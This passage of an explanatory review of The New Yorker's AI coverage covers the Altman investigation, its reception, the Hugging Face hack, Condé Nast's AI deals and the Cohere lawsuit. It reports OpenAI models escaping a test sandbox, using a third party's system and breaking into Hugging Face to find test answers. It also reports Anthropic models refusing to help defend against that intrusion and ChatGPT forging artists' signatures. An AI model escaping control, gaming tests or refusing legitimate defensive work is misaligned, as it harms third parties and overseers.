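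OpenAI calls the plan one of many ideas it considered for a time, and Brockman says he wasn't serious. According to Marantz, another defence was that they had talked about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it. Mowshowitz thinks the reporting shows the plan was rather serious, and the conversation with a donor supports that reading.

Amodei's complaint concerned a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company might at some point stop competing with other developers and start working with them. While OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger. When Altman denied that the provision existed, Amodei read it aloud to him and made another colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't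 remember this.

Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. One member, McCauley, heard about it from an employee who pulled her aside as she left the meeting.

In 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to make a superintelligent AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed the company was saving the better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

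These percentages are not strictly comparable. OpenAI promised a share of what it had secured by the date of the announcement, and that fixed amount would become a smaller share as the company grew, so growth could explain part of the gap. But when Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI dissolved the team the following year.

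Other allegations are about who could hold Altman to account. He had a private pact with Brockman and Sutskever to resign as chief executive if they both asked him to, and the board was alarmed to discover that he had in effect appointed a second board. All three men confirm the pact, though Altman disputes how the article characterised it and Brockman calls it informal and altruistic. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, the board member Holden Karnofsky objected that the deal undervalued the nonprofit. He voted against it according to notes taken at the time, but abstained according to the official minutes. OpenAI says several employees remember an abstention.

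Marantz gave a more recent example on the Radio Hour. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to launch autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national-security risk. Altman publicly supported Anthropic while privately negotiating for the same contract, which OpenAI got.

The number of people who call Altman a liar doesn't settle much about his honesty, because baseless stories about him have also spread widely. Farrow heard ugly claims about Altman's private life from officials, investors and rivals, and many people in the industry treated them as common knowledge. After months of checking, he found no evidence for them. He did find that intermediaries of Elon Musk, some of them paid by Musk, were circulating dossiers. Musk declined an interview.

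The documents are better evidence, and so is the fact that Sutskever and Amodei, who were never close, reached similar conclusions. Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals, and Karnofsky is his brother-in-law, so neither is a neutral witness. But in several cases Altman and OpenAI dispute what an event meant, or Altman says he doesn't recall it, without denying that it happened.

### What Altman believes

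Altman's biggest change of position happened in public. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that a superhuman machine might wipe people out simply because it was pursuing another goal. OpenAI appealed to such fears when recruiting, and programmers took significant pay cuts to join what they thought was the responsible lab. In June 2025 he wrote that "the takeoff has started". Under its charter, OpenAI arguably should then have considered working with its competitors. Altman now likened the alignment problem to the Instagram algorithms that tempt people to waste time.

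Marantz said of Altman, who now sounds less alarmed about AI than he once did, "either you were lying then or you're lying now". Remnick suggested that research might have made Altman less alarmed. Marantz answered that Altman doesn't make this argument and has instead redefined the problem. That is a fair criticism of Altman's explanation, but people often change their minds without being able to say why. Altman told the writers that he had adapted to changing circumstances.

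Farrow and Marantz also asked to interview OpenAI researchers who worked on "existential safety". A company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." The reply became one of the article's best-known lines, though it was a little unfair to the company. An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon responded that the alignment team still exists and is one of the company's largest research programmes. Mowshowitz accepts this and agrees that "existential safety" isn't a standard term, but he thinks most of the team's work is useful for present systems and doubts it will be enough for superintelligent ones.

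Farrow thought that Altman "very often wants what you want in this moment" and believes what he is saying while he says it. He did not see Altman as a villain. Altman attributes this behavior to a dislike of conflict. In a tense call after his firing, the board pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and he reportedly said, "I can't change my personality."

Farrow told Remnick that he had started the work unconvinced that AI would transform very much and had "emerged from this more convinced". He said that people don't have to believe in a scenario where a machine takes control of nuclear weapons to see AI's effects on jobs, warfare and an American economy that a few AI companies were propping up. AI's uses in medical diagnosis and severe-weather warnings also impressed him.

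### Reception

In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus praised the "strong reporting" and said it made a significantly stronger case against trusting Altman than his own earlier warnings had. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, discussed the possible fraud, the safety problems and the national-security questions raised by the countries plan and Altman's dealings in the Gulf. They ended by asking whether any of these legal issues could stop or correct OpenAI's course before the company went public.

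Others thought the article mostly repeated what was already known. The blogger Manton Reece, who had defended Altman a year earlier, called it a rehash of the board's old complaint with "very little new here". In *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, Reece thought the writers had focused on personality quirks and office drama when they could have reported on AI's effects on the economy and society. Mowshowitz found the article mostly fair, though inclined to make things look suspicious, and skipped much of it as familiar.

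The article contained more new material than Reece allowed. Even Mowshowitz, who had followed OpenAI closely for years, valued the details about the pact with Brockman and Sutskever and the confrontation over the Microsoft clause. But the overall story was familiar. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, pointed out that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* had already portrayed Altman as slippery. He wondered why the magazine's article and a Wall Street Journal piece on Altman's financial interests had appeared within a couple of weeks of each other. He guessed, while admitting this was speculation, that OpenAI had been losing ground to Anthropic, which made investors and staff more willing to complain about Altman.

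### The firebomb and the word "incendiary"

Early on 10 April 2026, a few days after the article came out, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set an outer gate on fire but hurt nobody. The authorities allege that less than an hour later the same man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas.

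That afternoon Altman published a blog post with a photograph of his husband and their child, hoping it would discourage the next attacker. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes the post at length. "Words have power too," Altman wrote, and mentioned "an incendiary article about me". He said someone had told him the day before that the article had made things more dangerous for him, and he had brushed this aside. Awake in the middle of the night, he now thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He also apologised to people he had hurt and said he was not proud of being conflict-averse or of how he had handled the old board.

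He soon took the adjective back on X, calling it a "bad word choice" after a "tough day", The Decoder reported in *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

The public evidence gives little support to the link he had suggested. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, describe a document that officials found on the suspect when they arrested him. In it he allegedly opposed AI and the executives of several AI companies, wrote about "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. Nothing they quote from it concerns the article, Altman's honesty or the events of 2023. About two years earlier, the suspect had joined the online forum of PauseAI, a group that warns about AI's dangers. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and that none of his roughly 34 messages explicitly called for violence.

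The article could still have affected his timing or choice of target, since it put Altman in the news that week. But a man who feared extinction already had a reason to be angry with the head of OpenAI. The profile can hardly explain why, the same week, someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, leaving a note that read "no data centers".

Several people instead blamed those who warn of extinction. According to Wright, OpenAI's policy chief Chris Lehane linked the attack to the dark view of humanity held by "the Doomers", and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called it the logical outcome of the title of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This explanation fits the suspect's writings better than Altman's suggestion did, but it is awkward for OpenAI. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, recalls in his Platformer column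 *Sam Altman's second thoughts* that Altman himself had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In 2023 Altman signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

Wright did not hold writers morally responsible for an attack they neither wanted nor encouraged. He thought one cause of the attack might be the perception that rich people were keeping such warnings from getting a fair political hearing. Brockman, for example, had given $50 million to a campaign group that opposes AI regulation. There is no direct evidence that this motivated the suspect either.

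### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running them on a benchmark called ExploitGym inside a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted internet access. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reconstructs the attack. The models found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages, and used it to get online. They then set up a base on an unsecured system belonging to a customer of the company Modal Labs, and from there broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

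The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape in their own systems only on the weekend of 18 July, according to a Reuters report that Forlini cites. PBS later reported that hundreds of agents took part.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a reasonable word if it meant conduct far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals of the model's own. The agents did show some caution, since every destructive command they sent to cloud services was simulated. The incident is a larger version of Matthew Hutson's coffee robot. Unlike Hinton's chess program, these agents could act in the world.

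The hack also set off an argument about open models, which anyone can download. Perrigo (2026) explains in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that safety advocates worry about these models because users can sometimes remove their safeguards, and because they are only a few months behind the leading closed models. Nvidia led a coalition of companies defending open models. Hugging Face's experience helped their case, because its engineers had switched to an open model from the Chinese firm Z.ai after Anthropic's models refused, on safety grounds, to do much of the work of fighting the intrusion.

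The magazine's staff were soon discussing rogue agents too. In September, Joshua Rothman talked about the competing accounts of AI in WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, and warned that people risk misunderstanding AI if they either exaggerate or minimise its power. In November, Remnick reviewed the year with the journalist Kevin Roose in WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*. By then Anthropic, a small start-up three years earlier, had gone public and become one of the largest companies in the world.

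Farrow and Marantz had asked whether people could trust Altman's word. The July attack raised the separate question of whether OpenAI tested its models safely, since even an honest chief executive could have run the same test with the same weak sandbox. In September The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of the story. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said the company added no security measures.

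## Editorial stance, business ties and place among other outlets

Some magazines have announced a policy on AI. In *Why We're Banning AI*, Current Affairs, a magazine of politics and culture, commits to "remaining handmade" and asks readers to make sure every publication they support does the same. The New Yorker doesn't seem to have published a similar statement about its own use of AI or the technology's dangers. Readers have to infer its position from its choice of writers and what its editor says on the radio.

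### Remnick's view and the range of writers

Remnick gave his own view of AI when he introduced the Altman episode in April 2026. He acknowledged that many people feared an AI bubble and that a few still thought the technology was overhyped, but said there wasn't much doubt that it would bring changes "as significant as the Industrial Revolution", according to WNYC Studios' transcript. An optimist such as Jensen Huang and a pessimist such as Geoffrey Hinton could both accept this claim, since it concerns only the size of the changes, so it doesn't commit the magazine's writers to either side.

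Remnick was less satisfied with his own interview of Altman, from a 2023 episode of the show that also featured Yoshua Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in some AI research. Remnick said it had been "like interviewing a cloud" and that he had left "not all that happy with myself". He replayed part of the interview for Farrow and Marantz. In it, Altman says that most people will go on working because they want to feel useful. When Remnick asks what this means concretely, Altman replies that everyone will have much more powerful tools, which will also raise the bar for being a productive member of society.

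That generous admission also explains why the magazine spent more than a year on the later article. In a single interview, Remnick could only press Altman on the answers he chose to give, while Farrow and Marantz could check Altman's answers against memos, notes and the memories of a hundred other people.

The November 2026 episode with Kevin Roose better shows the range of current coverage. Roose is a technology journalist whose new book, *The AGI Chronicles*, is about the race to build superintelligence, and he is not enthusiastic about AI. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* took its headline from the line "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths." He and Remnick had plenty to discuss, including the backlash against data centres in the midterm elections and a spy scandal at AI's most important hardware supplier.

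WNYC lists six New Yorker pieces as further reading. Joshua Rothman wrote two, one on whether AI will still take people's jobs and one on whether it can "go rogue". Stephen Witt reported on OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. Sam Kriss wrote about a Buddhist AI sect with designs on Silicon Valley. The other two are Vinson Cunningham's television column, "Is What We're Watching True or False?", and Brady Brickner-Wood's "The Mark of the Machine", from a column on internet culture. Kriss's article ran in the issue of 23 November, and the other five belong to regular sections of the website.

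AI is no longer a specialist subject at the magazine, since a television critic now has to deal with it. But it is hard to find a common position in this list beyond the assumption that AI matters.

### Deals with OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI was a business partner of Condé Nast, The New Yorker's publisher, when Farrow and Marantz were investigating it. On 20 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it would display material from Condé Nast's titles, including The New Yorker, in ChatGPT and in SearchGPT, a prototype search tool that linked directly to news stories. The agreement also lets OpenAI train its models on the material, according to Bloomberg Law's *Condé Nast, OpenAI Strike Multiyear Partnership in New AI Deal* (2024). Axios' *OpenAI strikes search deal with Condé Nast* (2024) reported that neither company disclosed the terms.

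Roger Lynch, then Condé Nast's chief executive, explained the OpenAI partnership in a staff memo that Condé Nast (2024) released the same day. He wrote that technology companies had spent a decade eroding publishers' ability to make money from their work, most recently through search, and that the partnership "begins to make up for some of that revenue". He also wanted proper attribution and payment for the company's intellectual property. Lynch praised OpenAI for being transparent, though its previous board had questioned Altman's candor nine months earlier.

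Roughly half an hour into the Altman episode, Remnick told listeners that Condé Nast had a deal with OpenAI, and with "other such companies". Marantz had just remarked that if you crunch all the words in the universe onto a chip, it can produce endless new ones, and Remnick said the deals were for that purpose. He described them as limited, and he thought many publishers feared that AI companies would "take it anyway" without paying.

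Meta is the latest of these companies. Two unnamed people told Davies (2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*) that Lynch disclosed a multi-year licensing deal with it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people, before he left to run the toymaker Mattel in early November 2026. Meta's publishing partners have revealed little about how such deals work, though its agreement with News Corp is reportedly worth up to $50 million a year. A consultant told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features, in which case Vogue is probably worth more to Meta than The New Yorker.

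Neither OpenAI's announcement of its deal with Condé Nast nor Lynch's memo mentions editorial control. The strongest evidence that OpenAI's money hasn't bought favourable coverage is the magazine's unusually long investigation of Altman, published about twenty months after the deal. One article can't rule out subtler effects, such as stories that nobody proposes. Because the price is secret, outsiders also can't tell how much Condé Nast would lose if OpenAI took offence and declined to renew.

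### The Cohere lawsuit

Remnick's fear that AI companies would take material without permission is also the basis of a lawsuit that Condé Nast and 13 other publishers filed in February 2025 against Cohere, a Canadian start-up that sells language models to businesses. They accuse Cohere of copying articles from their websites to train its models and of reproducing those articles in its answers. Tobitt (2025) reports in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* that the publishers supplied 75 examples, 50 of which allegedly included word-for-word copying.

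Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the case that November, and one of her examples came from The New Yorker. When asked about "the unknowability of the undecided voter", Cohere's model, Command, allegedly returned eight of an article's ten paragraphs with very minor changes. McMahon held that Cohere is free to repeat the facts in an article, but that the publishers had shown enough copying for a jury to consider. She left for later Cohere's argument that its summaries took very little of the publishers' wording, and her ruling only allows the case to continue.

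The publishers also complain about fake articles that Command generates under their trademarks. McMahon thought readers might well be fooled, especially since publishers have publicly licensed their work to other AI companies. By that reasoning, Condé Nast's deal with OpenAI makes a fake New Yorker article from another chatbot more believable.

The suit may also reveal how the publishers use AI. *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* (Weld, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered them in June 2026 to give Cohere their newsroom policies on AI. Those could include a policy that covers The New Yorker, if one exists.

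### An AI portrait and forged signatures

The magazine has openly used AI at least twice, in animated illustrations by the artist David Szauder. The second accompanied the Altman investigation and shows Altman in a blue sweater, looking blank, with a cluster of other Altman faces around his head and one more in his hands. According to the credit, Szauder generated it using AI.

In *Your article about AI doesn't need AI art*, Virginia, an art director at The Verge, calls Szauder's picture for The New Yorker "a jump scare". Virginia asked Szauder and the magazine how they had made it. Szauder had sent about 15 sketches to a senior art director. He already knew how he wanted to position the heads, and then shaped the faces with Photoshop and AI editing, correcting many flawed results by hand. He told Virginia that an image must first form "in the human mind, not in the machine".

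Szauder did much more than type a prompt and accept the result. In 2024, Ted Chiang set a standard in the magazine based on how many of the choices the artist makes, and Szauder would do fairly well by it. Virginia accepts this but still thinks the picture fails, because the faces don't consistently look like Altman, which a portrait illustrator could have fixed, and the backdrop looks like one from a school photograph. People who don't recognise the signs of AI imagery could also miss the joke. Virginia isn't alarmed by the decision to hire Szauder but sees a risk that such a prestigious magazine will normalise AI in a trade where it is already taking jobs.

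Six months later, ChatGPT was producing imitation New Yorker cartoons signed with the names of the magazine's real cartoonists, May (2026) reported in *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well*. One showed Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among heavenly clouds and carried Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER". The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker* described "a slew" of cartoonists in the same position.

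There is no evidence that the licensing deal caused this, and a model could have picked up the signatures from cartoons posted online. But Lynch had told his staff that OpenAI offered proper attribution, and putting an artist's name on a drawing the artist never made is close to the opposite. The problem resembles the publishers' complaint about articles that Command invented.

### Beside other outlets

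Other outlets have similar business ties. The Atlantic has a deal with OpenAI, and so does Vox Media, which owns The Verge as well as Vox and its Future Perfect section. Both companies have joined Condé Nast in suing Cohere. In *Harper’s Magazine, The Atlantic, and Big Tech* (2024), Harper's attacked The Atlantic for giving ChatGPT "unfettered access to mine every word" that it publishes online. Harper's had a commercial interest in the criticism, because it was promoting its own cover story on monopolies at the time. Still, Axios judged the Condé Nast deal to be similar in structure to The Atlantic's, and the objection applies to both.

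The outlets differ more in form. MIT Technology Review, for instance, published a reply to Oren Etzioni by Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe, so its readers saw experts argue with each other. The New Yorker usually writes at length about one person for a general reader, as it did with Nick Bostrom and Altman. Gary Marcus, Cal Newport and Jaron Lanier all wrote for the magazine while holding jobs in science or technology, but its longest pieces on AI came from reporters who had to learn the field as they went. One advantage is that a reporter who has just learned what alignment means is likely to explain it.

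This approach makes the magazine slower to publish. Reuters and The New York Times reported important details of the Hugging Face hack, and Karen Hao's book had already told much of the Altman story. The magazine added documents and detail. Essayists also move between outlets, and Chiang published his 2026 argument about machine consciousness in The Atlantic.

How often the outlets cover AI is harder to compare. The editors of the literary magazine n+1 counted more than a dozen New Yorker essays on generative AI and the life of the mind between April and July 2025. They thought the Times ran stories about AI therapists and AI boyfriends "almost daily". Neither figure includes all of a publication's AI coverage, so they don't show which outlet covers AI more often.

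### "AI-and-I"

n+1's *Large Language Muddle* (2025), which Truthdig republished under the same title, is the sharpest criticism of The New Yorker's AI writing as a whole. It calls the genre the "AI-and-I essay" and describes its usual pattern. The writer begins with alarming figures about students who cheat, adds anecdotes about friends who can't stop using chatbots, then tries one and is impressed. Hua Hsu, for example, had ChatGPT finish a scheduling task. D. Graham Burnett, a historian at Princeton, fed a 900-page course reader to a Google tool, listened to the resulting podcast while washing the dishes and thought it "straight-A work".

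The essay then gives up, according to the editors. It declares that an era has ended and offers the consolation that people, unlike machines, are fallible. "Are our worst qualities the best we can do?" the editors ask. They argue that resignation helps the companies, which market AI as inevitable, and that writers and editors still control what they publish. They want publications to refuse AI writing and make its use embarrassing.

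This is a funny and mostly fair description of the genre, but it is less fair to the magazine, because the editors picked essays about reading, writing and education. Chiang had already argued in the magazine against handing art to machines, and Newport's doubts about further progress came out only weeks before the editors' essay.

Their own confident claims about the technology have held up poorly. They wrote that improvement was already slowing with GPT-5 and would stall, and they called AI "the weak, narrow, crude machine". Coding agents started to work a few months later and serious new mathematics followed in 2026, so the writers they mocked for being impressed had noticed real progress.

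Oddly, this strengthens one of their complaints. If machines keep improving, a defence of human writing based on either human mistakes or machlines' mistakes will look weaker every year. The editors base theirs on the machines' mistakes. Chiang argues instead that part of a work's value lies in how it came to exist, which doesn't depend on mistakes of either kind.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues from the other direction that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who said the left had "completely abdicated their role in this discussion". Achiam has an obvious interest in people taking his company's technology seriously. But n+1's editors do want readers to refuse AI, and refusing to use a chatbot does nothing about a model that breaks out of its test. Some of The New Yorker's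 writers were nervous about AI, but they were at least asking what happens if the technology works.
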